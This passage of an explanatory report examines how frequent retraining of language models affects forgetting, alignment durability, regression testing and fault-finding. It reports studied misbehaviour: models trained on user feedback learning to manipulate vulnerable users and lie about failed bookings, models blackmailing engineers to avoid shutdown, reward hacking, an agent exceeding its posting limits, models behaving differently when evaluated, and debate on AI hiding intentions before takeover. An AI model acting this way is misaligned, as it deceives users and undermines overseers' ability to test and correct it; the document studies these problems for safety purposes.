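They also think developers often measure distance in the wrong place. A common safeguard penalises a model for moving away from its previous version, but calculates the distance on the new task. A model's answers about navigation could stay close to the old ones while its answers about medicine change. Luo and colleagues prove a limit on forgetting that uses the old task instead:

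change in average reward ≤ B × √(H × D / 2)

B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL distance per token on the old task. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, with answers of up to 500 tokens and a distance of 0.0001 per token, accuracy on the old task can fall by at most about 16 points. That is a loose limit for such a small distance. To calculate it, the developer needs questions from the old task, which it may not have kept. Luo and colleagues accept that distance on the new task is a fair substitute when the two tasks are similar, which may be why that measure worked better for Shenfeld and colleagues.

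Their method needs no old data. It records which weights changed most during earlier tasks and discourages later training from changing them again, and it reduced forgetting at all three model sizes they tested. Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, found that answers earning the same reward can be at very different distances from the previous model, and that this distance was strongly correlated with forgetting. A reward for correctness alone does not favor answers closer to the previous model.

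Forgetting can also come suddenly. *Taming the Implicit* (2026) followed models through six stages of training. Models trained with the best RL methods forgot little at most stages, then much more in the later ones, especially after a stage on mathematics and logic. A developer that sees little forgetting after four updates can't assume the fifth will cause as little.

Training on five very different tasks is a poor model of a service that retrains every few hours on similar work. Consecutive updates to a coding assistant should interfere with each other less than training on medicine and navigation does. But there would be hundreds of updates, and users' work could change a great deal over that time. These experiments don't show how much forgetting would accumulate.

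### Whether alignment training survives later training

A model can also lose its alignment training. *Retaining by Doing* included two safety tests among its measures of forgetting because earlier research had found that fine-tuning often makes models less safe, even when nobody intends it to. The small drops under RL are therefore mildly encouraging, but the averages combine safety with other skills, so they don't show how each changed.

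*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) argues that this happens because developers pretrain a model on vastly more text than they use to align it, so the aligned model behaves like a stretched spring, with pretraining pulling it back. To test this, the researchers saved checkpoints at successive points in post-training. They trained earlier checkpoints to imitate later ones and later checkpoints to imitate earlier ones. Training error was lower when a later checkpoint imitated an earlier one, with every model and dataset.

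The theory also predicts a "rebound", in which models with more alignment training return faster towards their pretrained behaviour when trained in the opposite direction. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which applies the theory to individual training examples, notes that larger models rebounded more strongly. Their performance fell quickly at first and then more slowly.

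If that trend held at commercial scale, it would be a problem for developers who retrain often. But the rebound experiments deliberately trained against the earlier alignment, which an ordinary update doesn't do. They show that such training easily returns a model to its pre-alignment behavior, but they don't establish how often ordinary training does the same.

Training can also change behaviour it wasn't meant to change. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. OpenAI's goblins were a similar but harmless case, in which a reward for one optional personality changed the model's style everywhere. A developer that tests an update only on the subject of its training data would miss both effects.

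### Learning to manipulate simulated users

User approval is a tempting source of training data because it is free and arrives constantly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a developer repeatedly trains on it. They began with Llama 3 8B, which Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, they had another language model play users talking to the chatbot and rate its answers, then retrained the chatbot on those ratings. They used the retrained version in the next round, much as a live training loop would.

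The conversations covered four situations:

- a user tells a therapy-style chatbot about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs
- a user wants to book a trip, but the booking software returns an error that only the chatbot can see
- a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking
- a user asks about politics in a way that reveals an opinion

The original model behaved well in almost all of the situations tested. Within a few rounds of retraining, the model began to encourage people's harmful urges, agree with extreme political views and claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Harmful habits it learned in one situation often appeared in others.

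At first, all the simulated users rewarded such answers, which isn't realistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version in which only 2% of users did. The model learned to recognise those users from their background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Some profiles implied that the person was gullible, but the result held without that clue.

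Standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks did not detect the problem. After training with 2% vulnerable users, the model scored about the same on them as it had before, so a release check based on these benchmarks would have passed every version.

The attempted repairs sometimes made the problem harder to see. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations but improved the model's benchmark scores. They also used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in several cases. In the booking conversations, this filtering stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk people out of their trips instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

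The study's main weakness is that no real people took part. A language model simulating a user may reward bad answers more consistently than a person would, and Williams and colleagues call their setup for the smoking conversations unrealistic. But they got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion weights. They also cite research from the same period in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead real evaluators about whether an answer was correct.

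Commercial products have since provided evidence too. OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users five months after the study, and Cursor's Composer later hacked its rewards. Neither company reported a model that singled out vulnerable users. That remains a laboratory result, although average scores would be a poor way to detect it in a product.

### Cases that the old version got right

Ma and colleagues' tests on toxic comments showed that an update can raise a model's overall accuracy and still break answers that used to be right. Researchers call each newly wrong answer a negative flip. Suppose the programmer's employer tests two possible updates to its coding helper on 1,000 past requests:

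| Result, old version then new | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 790 | 720 |
| Right, then wrong (negative flip) | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong, then right | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 190 | 120 |
| Accuracy before and after | 80% and 80% | 80% and 80% |

The average scores are identical, but update B fails on eight times as many requests that used to work. A flip can also affect safety if the old version refused a dangerous request and the new one answers it.

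Published rates may not be directly comparable because researchers calculate them differently. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which defined the measure for image recognition, divides the number of flips by the total number of cases, giving 1% for update A and 8% for update B. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the number of cases the old version got right, giving 1.25% and 10%.

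Sheng and Lu studied real updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, such as the update from Llama 3 to 3.1. In the five updates they focused on, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points. But on one set of programming problems, each new model failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 problems its predecessor had solved. In a problem from another set, two equally large groups of cars drive towards each other and the model has to count the collisions. Qwen 2.5 correctly multiplied the two numbers, but Qwen 3 used the formula for pairs within a single group.

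*MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flip rates above 60% in some updates, though summarisation tasks raised the count because even a tiny fall in a summary's score could register as a flip. Flips were more common when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. This seems worrying for frequent updates, which usually bring small gains, but the change from Llama 1 to Llama 2 is an imperfect comparison. Those are different models that can have similar scores, while two checkpoints made five hours apart should give the same answer to most questions.

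Developers can reduce flips by training the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on cases the old one got right. *MUSCLE* does this with a small add-on to the new model. In one update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, it cut the negative flip rate by about 41%. *FlipGuard* (2024) instead constrains the training that aligns a model with people's preferences. All such methods pull the new model towards the old one, so developers have to make sure the methods don't also preserve a fault the update is meant to remove.

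Another option is to send the riskiest requests back to the old version. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of requests, chosen by signs such as low confidence. In one mathematics test, this caught 40% of the flips. But the old version also got some answers wrong that the new one would have got right, and only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear overall gain, of 1.8 points. No single warning sign worked best for every task and update. The method also requires the old version to be kept running.

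### Whether a correction spreads and lasts

A developer usually finds a fault in one situation and wants to remove it from all of them. Anthropic reported a serious example in 2025: models from across the industry, including Claude, sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this, mostly in experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and similar models.

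Researchers first tried the obvious fix, training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests. This reduced the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

The most efficient training data was quite different from the tests. It consisted of conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, so Claude never has to resist temptation itself. Three million tokens of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, and without that step the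 misbehaviour rate was 19%.

Anthropic's commercial models followed a similar pattern. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods. The two models differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments, but it fits their main lesson that training on a test can remove the behavior the test detects without fixing the underlying fault. A developer that checks a fix only with the test that exposed the problem could easily conclude, wrongly, that the fix had worked.

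Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original fault mostly to Claude's safety training, which consisted largely of ordinary chat and included almost no tool use. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. They tried to change its expectations of how AIs behave with documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

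Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether the improvement lasted. They prepared several versions of a smaller Claude model, some with the documents and some without, and put them all through RL. The versions with the documents kept their advantage. But this was a favourable test because the RL itself rewarded harmless behaviour. It doesn't show that the correction would last through months of training on code or on users' approval. The researchers warn that training for capabilities is changing so quickly that developers can't assume standard safety data will keep working.

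Fixes for known faults may at least become faster to find. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to counter ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark that Claude had not used, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But Claude tackled one failure at a time, while a commercial model needs all its corrections to work together. Claude also needed benchmarks that already measured the fault.

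Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less optimistic at the end of the year. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from May, which came from carefully written data and a limited set of tests. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers can therefore rely less on written reasoning to check whether a correction has changed how the model decides, and the team is working on ways to check this by examining the model's internals.

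## The arithmetic of testing frequent updates

Researchers can spend weeks comparing two models in a laboratory, but a developer that retrains every five hours has to make such a comparison 4.8 times a day. Suppose the deployed version answers 80% of a certain kind of question correctly, and the developer wants to catch any update that lowers this to 77%.

### How many questions a comparison takes

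A test score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. With 100 questions, a model that is right 80% of the time will often score 76 or 84. To plan a comparison, the developer has to decide how much error to accept. The significance level is the chance of finding a difference between two equally good versions, and the power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Common choices are 5% and 80%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions, which takes this form when each version answers each question once:

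n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

Here d is the drop to detect, V is the variance of the difference between the two versions' scores on a question, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power.

If the two versions answer different questions, V is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.3371, and

n = 7.85 × 0.3371 / 0.03² ≈ 2,940 questions per version

If they answer the same questions, only the ones that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. Suppose these make up 10% of the test. A 3-point drop then means that only the old version is right on 6.5% of questions and only the new one on 3.5%. V is now about 0.10, and

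n = 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.03² ≈ 870 shared questions

Working backwards confirms both results. With 2,940 questions per version, the standard error of the difference is √(0.3371 / 2,940), or 1.07 points, so a 3-point drop is 2.8 standard errors. With 870 shared questions, the versions should differ on 87, about 57 in the old version's favour and 30 in the new one's. If the versions were equally good, the gap between those counts would have a standard deviation of √87, or about 9.3, so the expected gap of 26 (before rounding) is also 2.8 standard deviations. Both match 1.96 + 0.84.

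Real tests often need more questions than this because their questions come in groups. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one, so a test like that would need about nine times as many questions. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

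Smaller drops take many more questions to detect, because halving the size of the drop quadruples the number needed. Detecting a loss of 0.2 points takes 225 times as many questions as detecting a loss of 3 points, or about 196,000 questions answered by both models. Two checkpoints made five hours apart should disagree less often than two separate releases, which reduces the number needed, but the test still takes about 20,000 questions even if they differ on only 1% of them.

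### How often a sound update fails

A release gate only has to block drops, so it can use a one-sided test, which replaces 1.96 with 1.645 and needs about 690 shared questions. If it blocks 5% of sound updates (those no worse than the previous version), it will block one about every four days, since 4.8 × 0.05 = 0.24 a day. Each false alarm delays an update and takes up engineers' time, and after many of them engineers may start to ignore real ones.

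A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but the developer then has to either ask more questions or miss more real drops. The table still assumes that the versions differ on 10% of questions.

| Sound updates blocked | Time between false alarms | Shared questions needed for 80% power | 3-point drops caught with 870 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 days | 690 | 88% |
| 1% | 3 weeks | 1,120 | 68% |
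| 0.1% | 7 months | 1,720 | 39% |

These figures are for a single test. If a gate has 20 independent tests, on subjects such as date calculations and refusals, and each wrongly rejects 5% of sound updates, 64% of sound updates will fail at least one test. To keep that share to 5%, each test can wrongly reject only about one in 400 sound updates.

The true share of sound updates blocked may also be higher than the developer thinks. Kaplan cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. A gate set to block 5% of sound updates would instead block 16% to 26% of them, or roughly one update a day.

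Sequential tests make better use of the questions because engineers can check the results as often as they like and stop as soon as the result looks clear, and the test stays valid. An ordinary test allows only one check. If engineers check a two-sided 5% test at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first alarm, its false-alarm rate rises to about 14%.

One kind of test works like a bet with a starting stake of 1. It counts only the questions that exactly one version gets right, multiplying the stake by 1.3 when that is the old version and by 0.7 when it is the new one. If the versions are equally good, both outcomes are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1. The stake then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so a gate that blocks the update at that point has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

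With a 3-point drop, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 66 such questions, or 660 in all, which is hardly better than the ordinary test. With a 6-point drop (8% of questions favour the old version and 2% the new one), it takes only about 220 questions in all. The method therefore saves questions mostly when the drop is large.

Testing an update takes more work when people, rather than a computer, have to mark the answers. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, reduces this work by running the old and new versions on live requests and asking people to mark only some of the cases where the versions disagree. If the versions disagree on 1% of requests, accuracy can't have fallen by more than 1 percentage point, and nobody needs to mark anything. In replays of 785 updates, mostly to small classifiers, 56% of harmless updates passed without any marking. When marking was needed,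 the method required a median of 327 marked answers, compared with 2,906 for a random sample.

That shortcut is little use for a chatbot, because two versions will rarely word an answer identically. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) adds an AI judge that predicts the better answer to every question, while people judge a selection. In simulations where the two versions gave the same final answer to 85% of questions, the method needed between 23 and 159 human judgements to decide whether an update had helped, hurt or made no important difference. It needed between 128 and 1,535 when every answer differed.

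People still have to check some of the cases in which the judge is confident. A common method mostly skips those cases. In the hardest simulation, it needed 1,426 human judgements with a judge that was right 93.3% of the time, but 2,743 with one that was right 99.9% of the time. The skipped cases could include a confident mistake, so the test has to bet cautiously and takes longer to reach a conclusion.

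A developer can also limit the chance of ever reaching a false verdict over an endless series of updates. Balachandran does this by giving each test a smaller share of one error budget than the test before. With a total budget of 5%, the first test could get 3%. If tests run every five hours, the 1,752nd would come a year later and could get about one in a hundred million. The number of human judgements needed grows only logarithmically as the tests get stricter, so the 1,752nd would need about five times as many as the first.

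### Losses too small to block

Suppose each update lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, and the gate compares each update only with the previous version. With 870 shared questions and the 5% threshold, the gate would block such an update about 7% of the time, only slightly more often than one that did no harm. Fifteen of these updates, released over just more than three days, would lower accuracy by 3 points. A single update that lowered accuracy by 3 points would have an 88% chance of being blocked.

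A training loop that uses the same reward every time can keep pushing the model in the same direction, as when Composer learned to ask more and more clarifying questions. A skill that the reward doesn't measure could decline in the same way, with fifteen losses in a row, which would be surprising if updates were equally likely to help and hurt.

Chance can also cause a decline if the developer keeps every change that seems to help. *PACE* (2026) tested this with a small language model in an agent that revised itself. When the agent kept every edit that appeared to raise its score, it made about 15 edits, and its accuracy on unseen questions fell below its starting level. When edits had to pass a sequential test, it kept almost none and its accuracy stayed at the original level.

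Medical statisticians call this kind of decline bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for diagnostic software, using an approval rule that let an update lose up to 5 points on one measure if it gained on another. The simulated manufacturer kept proposing versions that lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating which measure lost. Both measures fell from about 79% to 72% when each version was compared only with the last, but stayed at about 78% when every version was compared with the first.

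Balachandran writes that the shared error budget rules out bio-creep, but it rules out only creep caused by false verdicts. If the tolerance is 3 points, a certificate that an update lost less than 3 points is correct for each of the fifteen updates, even if their losses add up to more than 3.

A fixed set of questions doesn't solve the problem either, unless the developer also fixes the baseline score. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a release test for a small model that trains on problems it sets itself. A new version may lose no more than 5 points on the test questions of any earlier release and no more than 2 on a frozen set of general tasks. If those losses are measured against the current release, a series of 0.2-point losses would still pass, even if the total exceeded the limit.

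Comparing with a fixed early version catches the slow loss, but as the model improves, the old score becomes too easy to beat. Feng and colleagues also simulated software that started at about 70%, improved for a while, then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The gate that compared with the first version approved 43 versions on average, many of them worse than the one they replaced, and ended at about 75%. The gate that compared with the last version approved about four and ended at 80%.

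The comparison also becomes less precise, because a new version will usually disagree with a year-old one on more questions than with yesterday's. If they disagree on 20% of questions instead of 10%, the test needs twice as many questions for the same precision. The questions can also leak into training data or stop resembling what people ask. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of questions and a fresh one. Only the fresh set requires running the old version again.

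A better rule compares each update with more than one earlier version. Two of the policies that Feng and colleagues tested required each update to be acceptable compared with every version already approved, and both did well in both simulations. One of them also set a new benchmark whenever a version proved better than the last benchmark. Such gates approve real improvements more slowly, and they become very slow if they have to limit errors indefinitely. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic gate.

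### Finding the update that caused a fault

When a fault gets through, the number of checkpoints that could have introduced it depends on how long it goes unnoticed. After three days there are about 14 (3 × 4.8), and after ten weeks there are 336 (70 × 4.8).

If the developer has saved every checkpoint, it can find the one that introduced a fault without testing them all. A binary search starts with the middle checkpoint. If the fault is present, it began there or earlier, and if not, it began later, so each test halves the number of candidates. Fourteen checkpoints take at most four tests, and 336 take at most nine. Programmers routinely search source code this way. *Fighting regressions with git bisect* (Couder, 2009) shows a search through 10,928 revisions of Linux that takes about 14 steps. The developer can also include changes to system prompts and filters in the search. If there were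 25 of those in the ten weeks, searching them along with the 336 checkpoints would still take at most nine tests.

Companies don't always keep every checkpoint. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) saved checkpoints at intervals because storing every training step would have been prohibitive. A developer that saved every tenth checkpoint could narrow 336 candidates to ten in about six tests, but would have to repeat some of the training to narrow them further.

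The search also relies on each test giving the right answer. If each is wrong 5% of the time, all nine will be right only 63% of the time. Henderson, Dorward and colleagues (2023), in *Flake Aware Culprit Finding*, addressed this problem at Google, where software tests sometimes fail even when the code is correct. Rerunning each test helped only up to a point, while the number of test runs kept rising. Their method gives each suspect code change a probability of being the cause, revises it after each result and chooses the next test accordingly.

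Faulty language models often pass tests, so engineers can't assume, as they could with code, that a pass rules out a fault. If a faulty checkpoint deletes a failing test in one session out of 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 sessions at each step of the search to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once.

A binary search also assumes that one update introduced the fault and that every later version has it. Suppose update 50 teaches the model a bad habit, update 100 adds a line to the system prompt that suppresses it, and update 251 removes the line. A search that starts from a sound version 0 and a faulty version 336 will test version 168, find nothing wrong and rule out every earlier update. It will end at update 251 and miss the training at update 50 that caused the habit.

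Interacting changes, which OpenAI suspected in the case of GPT-4o, cause a similar problem. If updates 60 and 200 are harmful only in combination, the search will identify only update 200. Among 336 updates there are 56,280 possible pairs, far too many to test one by one. With source code, a programmer can often apply update 200 to older versions and run a second search to find update 60. A change in weights depends on the checkpoint it started from, so engineers would have to retrain at each step, and eight steps of five hours each would take 40 hours.

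No single update causes a gradual decline. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) defines a behavioural shift as a change between successive checkpoints that exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 10 points. By that definition, a hundred successive losses of 0.2 points include no shift, although they add up to 20 points. A binary search would only find the checkpoint at which the total loss crossed the engineers' limit.

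Even correctly identifying the checkpoint where a fault began is less informative than finding the faulty revision in source code, which is usually short enough to read. A checkpoint differs from the previous one because of a huge batch of user data. If someone changed the reward that afternoon, the date may be all the engineers need. Otherwise, they still have to work out why the fault began.

### Faults that more questions won't find

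All of these calculations assume that the model behaves the same in evaluations as it does with users. Suppose it deletes failing tests in 2% of real sessions but never in evaluations, because it recognises them. The measured rate will be zero whether the developer runs 870 questions or a million, and the larger evaluation will make that wrong result look more certain. Using a sample of real requests, as Balachandran proposes, would make evaluations harder for the model to recognise.

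The calculations also apply only to faults that someone thought to measure. Adding questions to the tests OpenAI ran on GPT-4o, for example, would not have revealed its sycophancy. Even a test on the right subject can miss a rare fault. If one request in 10,000 triggers the fault, a random set of 870 requests has about an 8% chance of including one that does.

Some harms take longer to appear than any version lasts. If people become dependent on an assistant after six weeks of daily use, they will have talked to as many as 200 checkpoints by then, none of which was in use for more than five hours. The developer can't run a six-week test before each release, and the harm may not come from any single checkpoint. A holdback group that stays on one unchanged version could show whether the training loop as a whole is harming people, but the comparison would take at least six weeks.

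## Do small, frequent updates make alignment correction easier or harder?

A developer that updates a model every five hours struggles to test each version, while one that updates once a year releases twelve months of changes to everyone on the same day. People who work on AI safety disagree about which is worse, partly because the phrase "small, frequent updates" covers several choices that a developer can make separately.

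### The case for small steps

The argument has three premises:

1. A small update changes less than a large one, so when a fault appears, engineers have fewer possible causes to check and less to undo.
2. Frequent updates reach users sooner, so the developer hears about faults sooner.
3. When two versions are nearly alike, experience with the old one is a good guide to the new one, and no single update is a leap into the unknown.

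If all three hold, a developer can find and fix faults more easily by changing a model in many small steps than in a few large ones.

OpenAI's 2025 statement on safety relies mostly on the third premise. OpenAI reasons that if AI progress came in one sudden jump, people could only practise for it by treating today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to need. The company did this with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first withheld for fear of misuse. It now expects gradual progress and describes its method as "taking incremental steps, while measuring and testing continuously".

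Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, applies similar reasoning to training in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky. He argues that developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually rises, rather than aligning a weak system and hoping that its good behaviour survives a drastic jump in intelligence. He also expects developers to notice dangerous abilities early, because training favours models that do impressive things over models that hold back.

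OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a recent example of learning from deployment. OpenAI gave some employees a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The company's existing tests had not shown how persistently the model would pursue a goal past the limits people had set. For example, when told to post some results only on Slack, it published them on GitHub. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and began monitoring whole sessions instead of single actions. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks.

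This supports learning from deployment, but only weakly supports small steps. Earlier models usually gave up when they met such obstacles, so experience with them was a poor guide to this one. OpenAI could correct the model because few people were using it, and because the company was watching and could stop.

The first and third premises also depend on what "small" means. An update can take little work, change the weights only slightly or change behaviour only slightly, and only a small change in behaviour makes it predictable. When xAI accidentally restored a few lines of old instructions, Grok praised Hitler. A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a post defending Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that an update could be dangerous without making a model more capable, for example if it only scrambled the model's reasoning so that the monitoring system stopped working. A developer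 therefore has to measure how much behaviour has changed before it can call an update small.

### What software teams have found

Software companies have more experience with this question. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, has surveyed them for over a decade. In the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), Gene Kim recalls that many companies used to deploy new software only once a year because each deployment involved hundreds of error-prone manual steps. The 2013 survey suggested that reliability required much smaller and more frequent deployments. The usual explanation is that large changes are harder to check. InfoQ (2024) quotes Laura Tacho of the company DX as saying that AI coding tools add risk because they seem to increase the size of each batch of changes, not because they write "garbage code".

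The 2025 survey covered nearly 5,000 technology professionals. DORA measured batch size by the lines of code in a team's latest change, the number of changes in a typical release and the time one task takes. On teams with small batches, AI use was associated with a larger improvement in the product and less friction at work, but a slightly smaller gain in how effective individuals felt. DORA considers this a worthwhile trade-off, since people may feel effective because AI helps them produce a lot of code.

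These are comparisons between teams, and DORA warns against reading them as proof of cause. A well-run team may work in small batches and also make better products for other reasons. Teams can also be stable without being fast. About 40% of respondents belonged to groups that were both fast and stable, but another 15% belonged to a group that was stable and slow.

The survey also counts against the idea that quick repairs make frequent faults acceptable. DORA (2024) had linked AI use to slower and less stable software delivery. A year later, AI use was linked to faster delivery, but still to more instability. If faster fixes made up for this, instability should have done less damage on teams that used more AI, but DORA found no sign of that.

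Model weights are harder to repair than code, because rolling back one training update also discards the updates that came after it. The software evidence therefore applies best to the system layer, where engineers can change one instruction or filter at a time.

### The case against

Researchers need a model that stays the same while they study it. If a model is updated every five hours, a team that spends three weeks testing one checkpoint will finish about 100 checkpoints later. Its findings will still be true of the checkpoint it tested, though, and probably of close successors. That resolves the problem if the developer has kept the tested checkpoint, lets outsiders use it and measures how much the model has changed since.

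Later training can also undo a fix. Suppose a developer makes six updates a year, and each independently has a 5% chance of undoing a particular fix. The fix then has a 74% chance of lasting the year (0.95⁶). With 1,752 updates a year, the fix is as likely to last only if each update has about a 1 in 5,700 chance of undoing it. If each update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of undoing it, the fix has a 17% chance of lasting the year.

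A developer can prevent much of this by adding a test for every fault it fixes to the release gate, as OpenAI did when it built tests from its long-running model's failures. But such a test may cover only one form of a fault. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in a passage quoted in the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*. Companies trained early chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users found that asking for forbidden content in Portuguese still helped them get around the training. A test written only in English would have missed this after every update.

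Some faults appear much more slowly than updates arrive. Kim argues that when AI speeds up software development, the people controlling it have to speed up too. Automated tests can run faster, but slow harms, such as dependence on an assistant, take just as long to appear. Frequent updates make the cause of such a harm harder to identify, though they don't delay its discovery. The best way to address this is to use a holdback group, which tests the training loop as a whole.

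The last objection is that fast training rewards whatever pleases users immediately. A developer who updates a model every five hours can't wait a month to see whether a bug came back. But the schedule is only partly responsible, since GPT-4o also became flattering when OpenAI trained it on thumbs-up ratings in an ordinary update. A developer could also update every night using last month's outcomes, but those would reflect an older model's behaviour, and Cursor's method needs data from the current one. A fast schedule therefore makes quick approval the most convenient training signal, but doesn't force a developer to use it.

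### Whether the last step is a single test

Yudkowsky and Soares think no update schedule solves the main problem, which is that people can safely test an AI only while they can still stop it. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine someone deciding whether to make a co-worker, Bob, dictator of a country. Making Bob the mock dictator of a town first would be a poor test, because the townspeople could still stop him. Dividing an AI's training into 1,000 updates instead of ten allows 990 more tests, but each has the same flaw as Bob's trial in the town.

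In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, alignment researcher Boaz Barak argues that there will be many AI systems, which will start with an intern's work and move up to managing teams, and perhaps to running a real town. For disaster to come without warning, every one of them would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still failing at other things. Barak expects to see failures that grow in size. If humanity loses anyway, he thinks it will have "had many shots and missed them all".

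Clara Collier, who had criticised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues in the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED* that an AI could surpass human experts and still be far from able to take over the world. Takeover depends on how people and other AIs respond, as well as on the system's own intelligence. A commenter on *The Problem* similarly argues that three years of work with near-human systems would make it much harder to predict whether takeover was likely.

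Yudkowsky replied to Barak that "continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." Another participant in the same discussion objected that this doesn't show the generalisation will fail, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

A further comment considers a case in which AIs can reliably hide bad intentions above ability level X but can take over only above a much higher level, Y. Researchers could then catch and study deceptive systems only below X, but their methods would have to work all the way up to Y. Small increases in ability would provide more warnings below X, but even a thousand of them might provide none between X and Y. If an AI would become able to take over before it could hide its intentions, gradual increases would be useful throughout.

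In one case, OpenAI's long-running model openly told the user that it was working around a restriction, which is some evidence that today's systems are below X. But a model that successfully hid its behaviour would not have appeared in OpenAI's account. Lawfare's review reasonably calls the book's central thesis unproven, in part because nobody knows what will happen before the first superhuman system.

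Christiano accepts that developers have to succeed on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn a lot from experiments before it. He thinks the greater danger is that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time. Quick updates could make this worse, because a developer that patches each complaint within a day has satisfied customers and little reason to look for a common cause. One participant in the discussion of Barak's post warns researchers against patching failures this way, since a falling failure rate will look like progress.

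### Size, frequency, disclosure and reversibility

Most of these arguments are about one or two of four separate variables.

| Variable | What it means | How it affects correction |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much behaviour changes from one version to the next | Whether old test results still apply |
| Frequency | How often users get a new version | How long people can observe each version |
| Disclosure | Whether users can tell which version they have and what changed | Whether outsiders can link a fault to a version |
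| Reversibility | Whether anyone can run an earlier version again | Whether engineers can compare versions and roll back |

Suppose the programmer's employer can choose between two coding assistants. One developer slightly retrains its model every night, numbers each version, publishes what changed and keeps the past year's versions available. The other replaces its model once a year with one twice the size, under the same name and without notice, and deletes the old one. If the first assistant starts deleting failing tests, the programmer can identify the version, compare it with last month's and switch back. If the second does, she can't confirm that the model has changed.

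Companies have disclosed small changes and concealed more important ones. In May 2025, OpenAI announced a very small edit to GPT-4o's instructions about images. A year later, Anthropic limited Claude Fable 5's help with some AI research without telling users.

A developer can update a model more often without making each update smaller. If it splits an update that changes 10% of answers into ten that change about 1% each, the total change stays roughly the same and the case for small steps applies. If it instead makes ten full-sized updates in the time one used to take, the model changes ten times as fast. Users get each improvement sooner, but engineers have just as many possible causes of a problem to check after each update and much less time to check them.

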